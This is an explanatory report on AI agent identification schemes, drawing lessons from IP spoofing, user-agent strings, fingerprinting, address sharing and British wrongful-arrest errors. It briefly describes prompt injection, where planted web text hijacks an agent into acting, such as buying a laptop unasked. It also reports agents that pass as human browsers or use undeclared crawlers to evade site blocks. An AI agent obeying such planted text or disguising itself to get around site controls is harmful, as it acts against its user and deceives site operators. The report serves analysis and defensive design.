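# What the history of internet identity and attribution predicts for AI agent identification schemes

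## What agent identification schemes are meant to do

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or writing code, with limited human direction. Agent identification schemes are technical rules, and the institutions that run them, that let outsiders reliably learn what software an agent is, who runs it, whom it acts for or what it may do. Researchers, standards bodies, governments and identity vendors have proposed many such schemes since 2024. Most reuse parts of older systems, such as web certificates, signed phone calls and the checks banks make on new customers, which have track records long enough to learn from.

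### A disputed order

Suppose an online shop receives an order for a $2,400 laptop from a shopping agent. The payment clears and the shop ships the laptop. Nine days later the cardholder, Ana, tells her bank that she never ordered it. Ana does use a shopping agent, which a software company hosts for her, and she had asked it to look for a replacement for her old computer. The shop would like to know several things:

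- Which software sent the order?
- Which running copy of that software was it, among perhaps thousands?
- Which *operator* was behind it, meaning the company or person that runs the agent?
- Which user was it acting for? (The general term is *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.)
- What had that user permitted?
- Who pays for the laptop?

The order arrived under a name, say "ShopHelper 4.2", which is an *identifier*, a label for a party. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that any attacker can copy such a string into a request, so the label alone proves nothing. *Authentication* is checking that a party is entitled to the identifier it presents. If the name passes that check, the shop knows that the order came from ShopHelper's operator or from someone who had stolen the operator's credentials. It does not yet know which copy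 of the agent sent the order, or for whom.

It also doesn't know whether the agent was allowed to buy anything, and Ana had only asked her agent to look. Deciding what an authenticated party may do is called *authorization*. Heather Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it, and that an agent can show that it has authority to act without revealing who gave it that authority.

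*Attribution* means establishing which party performed an action and which person or organisation is responsible for that party. The operator's logs help by tying the order to Ana's account, but they would look the same in several situations where the software is genuine and the account is hers. Ana may have approved the purchase and regretted it, her son may have used her phone, a thief may have used her password, or the agent may have read a web page with hidden instructions to buy.

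*Accountability* means that someone can make the party that caused a harm explain it, repair it or bear a penalty. Card rules, the operator's terms of service and consumer law determine who pays for the laptop, and they could put the loss on the operator even if Ana's son pressed the button. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that tying an agent to a legal person can be useful even when that person is only partly responsible, as when an employee uses an agent, a manager reviews its work and a company employs them both.

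Many users make the shop's position worse by letting agents log in with the user's own password. The shop then sees Ana logging in and cannot tell from its records whether it was her or her software. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe this as a common pattern in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post. They object that it undermines non-repudiation, which means that a party cannot credibly deny its own action later. Companies do much the same internally. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite figures indicating that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate parties with their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

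### What the name refers to

"ShopHelper" could refer to at least three technical objects, and a scheme that identifies one of them may be useless for a purpose that depends on identifying another. The first is the model, a file of trained numbers called weights. The second is the software around the model, which includes the operator's instructions, the tools the agent may call, and the memory it keeps. The third is the running instance that dealt with Ana. Two products that share a model can behave quite differently. So can two instances of the same product, because their users told them different things or because an attacker compromised one of them.

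Even "instance" has two meanings. Chan and colleagues mean roughly a chat session, with one user and one history of interaction, and under their definition regenerating an answer starts a new instance. Engineers who run data centres usually mean a process or container on a particular machine, which Otsuka and colleagues list separately as a workload. A single machine may handle many sessions at once, so a credential that identifies the machine may not identify Ana's session. The session matters for the disputed order, while the machine matters for stopping a compromised server.

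Standards bodies have not settled this either. Flanagan reports that participants at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, discussed in San Francisco how loosely existing login standards have distinguished a piece of software from one instance of it.

The operator and the user, by contrast, are people or organisations that a court can summon. One party can be both. If Ana ran an open-source agent on her own computer, she would be its operator and its user, and no company would hold logs about her.

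### Keys, signatures and certificates

Nearly all the proposals use public-key cryptography. A party generates two linked numbers. It keeps one, the *private key*, secret and gives the other, the *public key*, to anyone who asks. To sign a message, the party's software first reduces the message to a short fingerprint, using a formula whose output changes unpredictably if even one character of the message changes. It then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce a *digital signature*, which anyone with the public key can check.

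RSA is one of the oldest such methods. In a small example, the public key is the pair n = 33 and e = 3, and the private key is d = 7. If the fingerprint of an order is 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. The shop computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the fingerprint it calculated from the order. If someone had changed the order on the way, the shop would have calculated a different fingerprint and the match would have failed. The method is safe only as long as nobody can find d from n and e. With n = 33 that is easy, because 33 is 3 × 11 and d can be calculated from those factors and e. Real keys commonly use an n of more than 600 digits.

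A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly this message, but not when they signed it. A thief who recorded a signed order could send it again, so careful designs require the signer to include the time and a random number that works only once.

Many agents now authenticate with an API key or a bearer token, a string that gives access to whoever presents it. NIST notes that such strings often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. Proof of possession is stronger because the agent signs each request with a private key that it never sends, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

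The shop also needs to know whose key signed the order. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, and a *certificate authority* (CA) is an organisation that others trust to issue such statements. The shop is the *relying party*, the party that receives an identity claim and decides whether to act on it. Its software already holds the CA's public key, which it uses to check the CA's signature on the certificate. It then checks the name and expiry date, and uses the key in the certificate to check the signature on the order. The rules, issuers and software that tie keys to names in this way make up a *public key infrastructure* (PKI). If a private key leaks, the issuer has to cancel the certificate before it expires (*revoke* it), and relying parties have to find out.

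This moves the shop's trust from the operator to the CA, so what the CA checked matters a good deal. An ordinary web certificate shows only that the key's holder controls a domain name, which a swindler can do too.

### The proposals and where they stand

The most developed research design is the agent ID. Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each instance of an AI system carry an identifier and attributes, which might include a description of the system, its record of past incidents, any certifications, and links to the agents that created it or that it created. They name three attacks that an ID must withstand. An attacker may alter the ID in transit, and they suggest preventing this with the encrypted connections that websites already use. An attacker may forge an ID in another author's name, which signatures and vouched-for keys would prevent. An attacker may also attach a genuine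 ID to a different agent. To address this, they borrow a technique from image provenance that binds a signed record to a particular output. They do not address whether the attributes are true or whether their author deserves trust.

One of the paper's examples shows what such an ID might add. A user sets an agent to run phone scams, and it creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make the calls. Each sub-agent's ID links to its parent. The telephone company stores the IDs with its call records, and the police follow the links up to the first agent and its user. The paper acknowledges that the police could perhaps find the user through internet addresses, only more slowly, and that the scammer could choose an operator that issues no IDs or run the agents himself. It suggests that the telephone company refuse service without an ID, but this relies on companies that may not want to turn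 customers away. The paper recommends limited experimentation for the time being, with services still open to agents that have no ID.

The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues separates the ID from two things it can carry. *Identity binding* means authenticating a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, and linking it to an agent or its actions. *Certification* means making, checking and withdrawing claims about how an agent behaves. Chan and colleagues stress that binding a name to an agent does not require publishing the name, because an intermediary could hold it and release it for a legal claim, as internet providers now do for criminal investigations. Both papers offer designs and open questions for others to build on, but neither specifies a protocol that a shop could install.

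In a narrower approach, automated clients sign their web requests so that a site can check which operator's key was used. The main example, Web Bot Auth, is a draft internet standard.

A more immediate option for companies that want to manage their own agents is to extend the identity systems they already use for staff and software. NIST has taken this approach. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should last or expire with the task. They also asked, among other things, how an agent proves its authority for a specific action and how to bind that action to a human approval. The candidate standards are mostly familiar. OAuth lets a user grant a program limited access without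 handing over a password, and OpenID Connect adds login to OAuth. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs. SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across systems.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference session on 10 November. The publications since then have been guidance. The August post warned against shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad permissions. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post on design principles by Harold Booth and colleagues, came out on 27 October. The demonstration project that the concept paper was meant to prepare was still "planned" in November.

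Ana's shop would get little from it anyway, because the concept paper limits the first effort to agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The paper says later rounds could cover public-facing agents. It starts with enterprises because they have more control over their agents and can observe them better. With consumers' agents, according to the August post, a business has little or no control over the agent's identity and may struggle to tell agents from humans. The most advanced work therefore addresses settings where the parties already know each other.

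Industry groups are working on the same problem. In March, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) set out principles for companies. The same month, a working group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that people expect fine-grained results from an identity layer that is still maturing. Otsuka and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review of ten standards and guidelines. They rate only SPIFFE and its companion standard WIMSE as ready for production, and these authenticate a running program but do not determine what it may do. OAuth can handle one grant from a user to a program, but not a *delegation chain*, in which authority passes from a person to an agent and on to further agents or services.

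Other proposals would set up registries of known agents or issue credentials tied to a verified company or person. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists two organizations among those working on such credentials: GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for login without passwords. According to NIST, FIDO's work on binding agents to users was still in its early phases in August. Forkast (2026) reported that no single agent identity standard had been ratified by the middle of 2026.

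### Which aims need a name

Proponents want identification for different reasons. Flanagan lists liability, better service for the agent's user, security and commerce, and adds that a service may not need to identify the agent for some of these. She treats access control under security, but it should be listed separately because it shows most clearly that permission and identity are different things.

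| Aim | What the relying party has to learn | Is a named human necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A person or company that can pay or answer in court | Sometimes, and usually only after a dispute; often the operator will do |
| Security | Whether this is the agent that misbehaved before, and whom to alert | Rarely; a stable identifier and a contact at the operator are enough |
| Access control | Whether someone with the right to grant this permission did so | No, unless the permission depends on who the person is |
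| Commerce | That payment is good, and whether the customer is a person or an agent | Not for the sale itself, though payment and delivery may reveal a name |

For security, blocking a misbehaving agent achieves nothing if its owner can return a minute later under a new identifier. The same weakness allows a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Either the identifier must be difficult or expensive to replace, or the site needs evidence that a distinct real person is behind it. That evidence need not include a name. Chan and colleagues note that a credential could disclose only that some real person is responsible.

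Liability is the best argument for names, though even there a sealed name may be enough. Ana's shop doesn't need anyone's name while the order goes through. When the dispute starts, it needs a party to claim against, and an operator with assets and an address is more useful for that than a consumer who says she was asleep. The argument for a human name is stronger when the user runs the agent herself, or when a law requires one, as banking law does. SpruceID (2026), an identity software company, made the same distinction in its reply to NIST. It recommended cryptographic authentication for agents in general, but ties to human actors only "in scenarios that require it".

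### Choosing fair comparisons

Much of the case for agent IDs relies on analogy. In their two papers, Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to aircraft tail numbers, product serial numbers, car licence plates and website certificates. Some of these analogies are better guides than others. A car is large and expensive, it uses roads that a state controls, and police can pull it over, whereas a new agent costs almost nothing to start and can reach a shop from any country.

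A fair precedent should do the same job as the part of the agent scheme it is compared with. The history of web certificates, for example, is relevant to vouching for names but much less so to granting permission. The precedent should also have been used among strangers, some of them hostile. It should divide costs and benefits in a similar way, so if websites must pay to check credentials that mostly benefit others, the precedent should have the same imbalance. And someone should have measured the results. Internet addresses, web certificates, routing records and signed phone calls meet these conditions fairly well. Bank customer checks differ because the law requires them, so they are a guide to what compulsion achieves.

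Agents also differ from anything those systems identified because they are easy to copy. Anyone with the files can start a second agent with the same model, instructions and keys, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that nothing can ensure an instance is unique unless it is bound to particular hardware. But large websites already use one certificate on many machines, which works because the certificate names the site and makes no claim about the machine. Experience with operators' names should therefore carry over well to agents, though experience with identifying single devices should carry over much less.

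Many agents are also short-lived. One that ran for forty seconds will be gone by the time Ana complains, so attribution depends on what the operator recorded and how long it kept the record. Agents also act so quickly that one with a stolen credential can do a great deal before anybody reads the first alert. Asking a person to approve each step is a weak remedy. NIST warns that people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading.

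The difference with the least precedent is that text can hijack an agent. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other text the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time, based on developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rate had been falling, and newer models may do better. A home computer infected with malware is a partial parallel, because its internet address points to an owner who didn't direct its actions. But the malware's author had to break into that computer, whereas an agent can be hijacked by reading a public page during its normal work, while its keys and permissions remain valid. Lessons from systems where the holder of a key also controlled what it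 signed therefore apply less well to agents that read text from strangers.

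## Identifiers that anyone can forge

Data crosses the internet in packets. Each packet begins with a header that holds two IP addresses, the numbers networks use to find machines: a destination address and a source address, which the receiver uses to send a reply. The sender's own software fills in both. A router needs only the destination address to pass the packet on, so a packet with a false source address normally arrives just as one with a true source address would.

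Clark (1988) recounts in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* that the military agency funding the work wanted service to continue after part of the network was lost, and cared much less about accounting for who used the network. *Making the Unaccountable Internet* (2022), a study of the internet's predecessor, the ARPANET, treats unaccountability as something that emerged as the system developed.

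### What forging an address allows

Forging the source address, or *spoofing*, is most useful to someone who doesn't need a reply. An attacker can flood a website with packets under thousands of invented addresses, so the site has no stable address to block and nobody to complain to. In a reflected attack, the attacker sends short requests to other servers with the victim's address as the source, and the servers send their replies to the victim. If each reply is fifty times as long as the request, 10 megabits of requests per second become 500 megabits of unwanted replies, and the victim sees only the servers' addresses. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019), a study of spoofing, cites attacks on the software site GitHub in 2018 that reached 1.35 terabits per second.

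Spoofing can also hurt the party whose address the attacker uses. Luckie and colleagues report that in April 2019 someone ran suspicious scans of the internet using the spoofed addresses of large American banks. The addresses ended up on blacklists, and people whose security software relied on those lists could no longer reach their banks. A registry that recorded incidents against the unverified names of AI agents would be open to the same attack.

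Someone using a false address cannot easily exchange messages with a web server. Before a browser and a server exchange anything else, the server sends a random number to the address the browser gave, and the browser has to send back a number derived from it. If the address is false, the random number goes to somebody else, and the forger has roughly one chance in four billion of guessing it. The order in Ana's dispute therefore came from a machine that could receive replies at the address the shop recorded, although connecting that address with a person is a separate problem.

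### Filtering at the edge

A remedy has existed since at least May 2000, when Ferguson and Senie (2000), in *Network Ingress Filtering*, set out a best practice usually known by its number, BCP 38. Engineers now call the technique *source address validation*. It works at the point where a provider collects its customers' traffic:

1. The provider knows which addresses it has assigned to a customer's line, say 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255.
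2. When a packet arrives from that line, the provider's router compares the source address with this range.
3. A packet from 192.0.2.17 goes through. The router drops a packet that claims to come from 203.0.113.9.

The check has to happen close to the sender, because a router a few networks away handles traffic from thousands of places and has no short list of permitted sources. Researchers proposed methods for tracing forged packets back through the network in 2000 and 2001, but nobody deployed them because running and coordinating them took too many resources.

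Even a working filter ties a packet only to a range of addresses, which may cover more than one machine. Luckie and colleagues examined about 15,000 connections with some filtering that used IPv6, the newer address format. On about 70%, a computer could forge addresses within the smallest standard block containing its own. That does little harm, because such a block normally belongs to one customer. On another 21%, it could forge addresses from outside that block.

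A provider that filters out forged traffic from its own customers protects other networks, but forged traffic from those networks can still reach it. It also has to keep its filter lists accurate. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) calls this a misalignment of incentives, because the provider bears the cost while the rest of the internet benefits.

Incentives are only part of the explanation. A network can protect its own machines by dropping incoming packets whose source addresses are forged to look internal. Yet 67% of the IPv4 networks that Luckie and colleagues tested lacked this filter in at least one place, a larger share than lacked the filter that helps only others. (IPv4 is the older and still common address format.) Ignorance and lack of time probably matter too, and an earlier survey of 84 operators found both.

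### Twenty years of Spoofer measurements

A researcher generally needs a machine inside a network to find out whether it filters packets with forged source addresses. CAIDA, an internet measurement group at the University of California San Diego, relies on volunteers who install a program called Spoofer, which sends such packets to CAIDA's receivers. If the packets arrive, no network on the way filtered them. The project began in 2005, and since 2016 the program has run in the background, testing each new network the volunteer's computer joins and repeating the test up to once a week. In the 39 months after that change, the project collected more than 414,000 test sessions, compared with about 23,000 in the previous eleven years.

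The table gives the share of tested networks from which at least some forged packets escaped. A network here means an *autonomous system*, a set of addresses under one organisation's routing policy. Many home routers use network address translation (NAT), which lets several devices share one public address, and these routers often block or rewrite forged packets themselves. Tests without NAT therefore show the provider's own filtering more clearly. The figures for 2006 and 2019 come from Luckie and colleagues, and those for 2026 from CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*.

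| Tests | One week in May 2006 | Year to August 2019 | Year to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 without NAT | 20.4% | 30.5% | 26.0% (202 of 777) |
| All IPv4 | – | 25.2% | 21.6% (579 of 2,686) |
| IPv6 | – | 32.1% | 29.0% (244 of 842) |

The small fall since 2019 may be real, or it may reflect changes in which networks were tested. Volunteers determine which networks CAIDA can test, people who care about security are more likely to volunteer, and the mix of networks changes from year to year. The safer conclusion is that 26 years after BCP 38, forged packets still get out of roughly a quarter of the networks tested.

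CAIDA also tried to persuade operators to fix the problem. Its staff sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test, with no measurable effect on outgoing filters. In April 2018 they began posting monthly lists of failing networks to operators' mailing lists, and the number of repairs they detected doubled, from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. Public embarrassment seems to help, but by August 2019 the team had found repairs in only 352 blocks of IPv4 addresses and no sign of repair in 4,480.

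Networks that promise to block packets with forged source addresses do not always do so. Most members of MANRS, an industry programme for good routing practice, had publicly committed to this kind of blocking, called source address validation. In tests that the members probably ran themselves, 11% of their networks let forged packets out. In tests probably run by visitors, 25% did, slightly more than the 22% of networks in general under similar conditions.

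Luckie and colleagues also consider making networks legally liable for attacks that start from them, but a victim would first have to show where the forged packets came from, which spoofing conceals. They conclude that the long tail of unfiltered networks will probably shrink only if equipment makers turn filtering on by default. The equivalent for agents would be agent software that identifies itself unless someone turns that off.

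### Names on the web

With each web request, a browser also sends a line of text called the *user-agent string*, which names the software and its version. A crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, might send "ExampleBot/1.0". Whoever writes the software chooses the string, and nobody checks it.

Site owners use these names in *robots.txt*, a text file at the top of a website that lists which crawlers should stay out of which pages. The file works only if a crawler's programmers make it fetch the file, find the rules for its name and follow them. A site can also refuse any request whose user-agent string is on a blocklist, but this works only against crawlers that give their real names. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports that many AI companies' crawlers follow robots.txt, while agents that browse for a user often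 do not.

Some operators also publish the IP addresses their software connects from. These are a much better check because a web request needs a two-way connection, so an impostor cannot simply forge an address on the list. But the method fails for an agent on the user's own computer, whose requests come from the same home IP address as the user's.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined how 30 prominent agents identified themselves at the end of 2025. Seven had stable user-agent strings and published IP address ranges. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local IP addresses, so their requests resembled a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

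The most widely repeated finding is that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. This figure counts missing documentation. The researchers read public material and wrote to the companies, only four of which sent substantive comments, but did not test how the agents behaved. Thirteen of the 30 are also business platforms, whose makers generally leave disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent. Some of the 21 may well identify themselves in practice, but a website cannot rely on an undocumented practice. Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, that websites can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and scrapers apart.

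### Cloudflare against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, was getting around websites' blocks with undeclared crawlers that had generic signatures. Cloudflare provides hosting and security services to more than a fifth of all websites, and it sells protection against bots. Perplexity publishes separate user-agent strings for its crawler and for fetching pages at a user's request. It argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant", so robots.txt rules meant for crawlers should not restrict it. Amazon later threatened legal action over Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

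The two companies are partly arguing about different things. Cloudflare's charge is about who sent certain requests. A generic user-agent string doesn't identify the sender, so Cloudflare had to infer it from other evidence, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the answer. Perplexity's defence is about whether fetching one page for one person counts as crawling. That is a reasonable question, since robots.txt dates from a time when automated visitors were crawlers. But even if Perplexity is right, its argument justifies ignoring robots.txt, not withholding a name, because an agent acting for one person can still say who operates it.

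Operators have a reason not to identify their agents, because a site can block an agent that names itself. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) sent seven agents to their test site with Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots turned on. The controls fully stopped only Manus, and the researchers think this was likely because Manus identifies itself. The other six finished their tasks. As with source address validation, the party that behaves well is at a disadvantage, but here the disadvantage is more direct because the operator's own customers find that their agent no longer works.

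### Recognising agents by their traits

When a visitor offers no proof of identity, a site can still guess it from traits the visit reveals, a method called *fingerprinting*. These traits can be technical, such as screen size, fonts or the order in which the browser lists the encryption methods it supports, or behavioural, such as the rhythm of typing and scrolling. Researchers send known agents and people to a site they control, record their traits, and train a classifier, a program that learns which combinations go with which kind of visitor.

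Three teams published such studies in May and June 2026. Wang and colleagues had agents and students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on an imitation website. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent visitors through seven pages with small puzzles, such as a button that appears only when the pointer passes over a panel. Fayolle and colleagues used only technical traits, not behaviour. Some results below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if the classifier finds most of an agent's visits and seldom mislabels other visitors as that agent.

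| Study | Agents | People | Best result | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7, with 1,000 visits each | 56 students on their own computers | F1 of 1.00 with all traits | F1 of 0.63 to 0.80 from behaviour alone, on a task missing from the training data |
| Kang and colleagues | 6, with 30 sessions each | 30 volunteers | 100% accuracy over a whole session | F1 of just over 0.60 after three requests |
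| Fayolle and colleagues | 6, within 1,383 visits by all kinds of visitor | The researchers, on two Linux computers | 99.3% accuracy with all traits | 45.4% accuracy from encryption settings alone |

These results show that Staufer's remark is too strong for a site willing to collect this much data. Behaviour was especially informative. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people moved the pointer continuously across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Kang and colleagues found that the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost identical at the network level but differed clearly in how they used the mouse and keyboard.

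The classifiers would probably do worse on a real website. All three can choose only from the visitors they were trained on, so they would label a new agent as an old one or as a person. The people in the data were also few and unrepresentative. To protect volunteers' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them use a researcher's laptop, so a classifier could partly identify humans by recognising that laptop's connection. No person in Wang and colleagues' data shared a browser fingerprint with an agent, but the paper warns that this could easily happen in ordinary use. It is most likely when an agent runs in its user's own browser, as some popular ones do.

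Agents also change. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during a four-month project, and Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions. Wang's and Fayolle's teams both expect an arms race, because an operator who wants an agent to pass as human has some control over every trait the site measures. A fingerprint is harder to fake than a user-agent string, but it contains no secret that only the real agent holds.

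When agents make up a small share of visits, even an accurate classifier can flag as many people as agents. Suppose Ana's shop gets 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them from agents, and its classifier catches 99% of the agents and mistakes only 1% of people for agents. It will flag 990 agents and 990 people, so if the shop blocks everyone it flags, half of those it turns away will be human customers. Waiting for more evidence would reduce the errors, but a scraper may have copied the data it was sent to collect within the first few requests.

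Even a correct match would identify only the product. Browser Use, which appears in all three studies, has an open-source version that anyone can run, so a site operator cannot tell from the match who is running that copy or for whom. In Ana's dispute, a fingerprint might help show that software placed the order, rather than Ana clicking through it herself.

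## Tracing an internet address to a person

When software offers no proof of who sent it, investigators usually start from its IP address. Ana's dispute involves two addresses. The shop recorded the one the order came from, which leads to the data centre of the software company that hosts Ana's agent. That company recorded the address from which somebody logged in to Ana's account and asked for a laptop. Neither address is likely to be forged, since both connections needed replies. If the login came from Ana's home, a thief in another city becomes a less likely explanation, so investigators have reason to find out whose connection it was.

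To get from the login address to a person, someone has to join records that several parties keep for their own reasons.

| Link | Record needed | Who holds it | How long it lasts | How the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login to address | Server log | The website or agent operator | As long as the holder chooses | The log lacks a port number or an exact time |
| Address to network | Public register of address blocks | Address registries | Indefinitely, though it may show only the current holder | It gives a company, not a customer |
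| Address to subscriber | Log of which customer had which address | The internet provider | The provider's choice, or a period set by law | Customers shared the address, or it changed hands |
| Subscriber to household | Billing and installation records | The internet provider | At least as long as the account | The street address is wrong or out of date |
| Household to device | Router log, or the devices themselves | The household | Often no log exists | A guest, a neighbour or a relay used the connection |
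| Device to person | Files, accounts, testimony | The household | Until someone deletes or forgets it | People share the device, or malware controls it |

Anyone can look up which company holds a block of addresses, but only the provider can say which customer had one of them at a given time. It normally tells only the police or someone with a court order, and it can do so only if it kept the record. Clark and Landau point out in *Untangling Attribution*, a paper for a US workshop on deterring cyberattacks, that providers often decide for themselves whether to keep these records. British ministers can order a provider to keep such records for up to a year, while the United States has no general law of this kind.

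### Many subscribers behind one address

The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. Providers with more customers than addresses now use *carrier-grade NAT*, a large version of the address translation in a home router. Equipment in the provider's network replaces each customer's address with a public one that many customers share. It tells their connections apart by *port*, a number from 0 to 65,535 that accompanies the address in each packet. To trace a connection to a customer later, the provider has to record who had which port and when.

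Suppose 600 subscribers share the address 198.51.100.7, and the operator of Ana's agent logged the login at 14:03:27 from port 40112. The provider's records for that port might look like this:

| Port | In use from | In use until | Subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40112 | 14:03:04 | 14:03:24 | No. 118 |
| 40112 | 14:03:26 | 14:03:41 | Ana |
| 40112 | 14:03:43 | 14:04:10 | No. 502 |

With the port and the exact second, the provider finds Ana. If the operator logged the time only to the minute, there are three candidates. If it logged the second but no port, the candidates are all the subscribers with a connection open at that moment, perhaps 250 of the 600. A wrong time is worse than an imprecise one, because the provider can name the wrong person with no sign of an error. If the operator's clock was four seconds slow, for example, its log would show 14:03:23 and the provider would name subscriber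 118. A provider that also recorded which sites its customers visited could catch some of these mistakes, but doing so would reduce their privacy.

The standard advice to website operators came out four months after the pool ran dry. Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues (2011), in *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers*, also known as RFC 6302, recommend that servers log three things besides the address:

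- the source port;
- the time, accurate to the second, taken from a traceable time source and preferably in UTC, because time-zone details can get lost as a report passes from one organisation to the next;
- the transport protocol and the destination port, if the service uses more than one.

They call for timestamps accurate to the second because some carrier-grade equipment reuses a port almost immediately. They don't cover how long to keep the logs or what providers should record. A later draft submitted to the IETF, *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, states that servers still did not routinely log source ports and that this made suspects increasingly hard to identify. The advice has the same weakness as source address validation, because the website does the extra logging but mostly other people benefit.

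Sharing on this scale is now common. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) measured it using the logs of a large content delivery network, a company that serves web pages for many sites. One household's requests come in irregular bursts, while the total from hundreds of households rises and falls smoothly each day, so the researchers looked for addresses whose hourly traffic followed a daily cycle that three simple waves could reproduce well. When they pooled traffic from ordinary home addresses, the total consistently passed this test once it covered 75 subscribers. In one week of July 2025, fewer than 2% of active IPv4 addresses passed, but they produced more than 40% of the traffic, and that share had been growing. The test would often miss sharing among a few dozen users, so the full extent of sharing is greater. Massive sharing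 is much rarer in IPv6, but only 55% of the top providers that share IPv4 addresses this heavily also offer IPv6.

### Traffic through someone else's home

A trace can also succeed at every technical step and still end at the wrong person. *Residential proxy* services sell the use of other people's home connections. A program on a household's computer or television box relays the customer's traffic to the website, so the website logs the household's internet address. The program may have arrived inside a free app or as malware. The internet provider correctly names the subscriber, and a search might even find the device that sent the traffic, but the customer is somewhere else. To find the customer, investigators need a log of the device's incoming traffic or the proxy service's records, and either may not exist.

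Clark and Landau offer, only as an illustration, the idea that home routers should log connections under the householder's control. If a householder failed to keep the log, the provider would start logging that household's traffic instead, so the penalty would be a loss of privacy.

### Documented mistakes

The best public record of failed traces comes from Britain, where police must report to an independent commissioner any errors they make in obtaining communications records. The *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* for 2016 has a chapter on IP addresses because mistakes with them had led police to arrest the wrong people for extremely serious crimes. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) took over the work in 2017, and The Independent reported how many people were affected by errors that year.

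| Year | Investigations | Wrongly searched, arrested or interviewed | Wrongly visited by police |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 35, of which 29 found serious errors | 7 cases | 9 cases |
| 2017 | 33, of which 24 found serious errors | 11 cases, 19 people | 7 cases, 10 people |
| 2024 | 9, none serious enough to notify those affected | None | 9 cases |

These figures include mistakes with telephone numbers and other records, but IOCCO traced many of the worst cases to IP addresses, and IPCO's report on 2024 still described these as the biggest risk. Such errors are rare relative to the number of requests. In 2024 there were 1,730 reportable errors of all kinds, most of them harmless, and 345,567 authorisations. The fall in wrongful arrests is probably real, since a strategy developed in 2017 requires a second person to check the work. But the figures exclude errors that nobody noticed, and IPCO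 can classify an error as serious only if a public authority made it. Telecommunications companies made 360 of the 1,730 errors.

Most of the IP address errors that IOCCO described were typing mistakes. According to International Times' *IP address errors lead to wrongful arrests*, one mistyped digit led police to Nigel Lang's partner, and they arrested Lang in a child abuse investigation. He had worked with troubled young people, and by March 2017 he was unemployed and afraid to return to that work.

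Wrong times and dates caused other errors. IOCCO reported that one force took the addresses from two suspects' most recent logins and asked who had held them on the earlier dates when images were shared, apparently without realising that addresses pass from customer to customer. In a case from IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, an official selected 2019 instead of 2018 in a provider's system, and police arrested an innocent customer. A provider's time-zone fault in 2017 may have shifted the results of 19 requests by an hour, and IPCO found that police had acted on four of them.

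The subscriber's details can be wrong too. In a 2016 case that IOCCO described, a police force checked an address twice, for two separate crimes, and got the same wrong household both times because someone had entered the wrong house number when setting up the account. At another provider, billing and installation addresses no longer matched. Police searched two homes, arrested one occupant and found nothing on the devices. According to IPCO, the fault was discovered only when a third investigation led to one of the same homes and officers asked the provider to check. A second check is useful only if it uses a different source, such as the electoral roll. IOCCO noted that police sometimes skipped this step when children lived at the address, because waiting might leave a child in danger.

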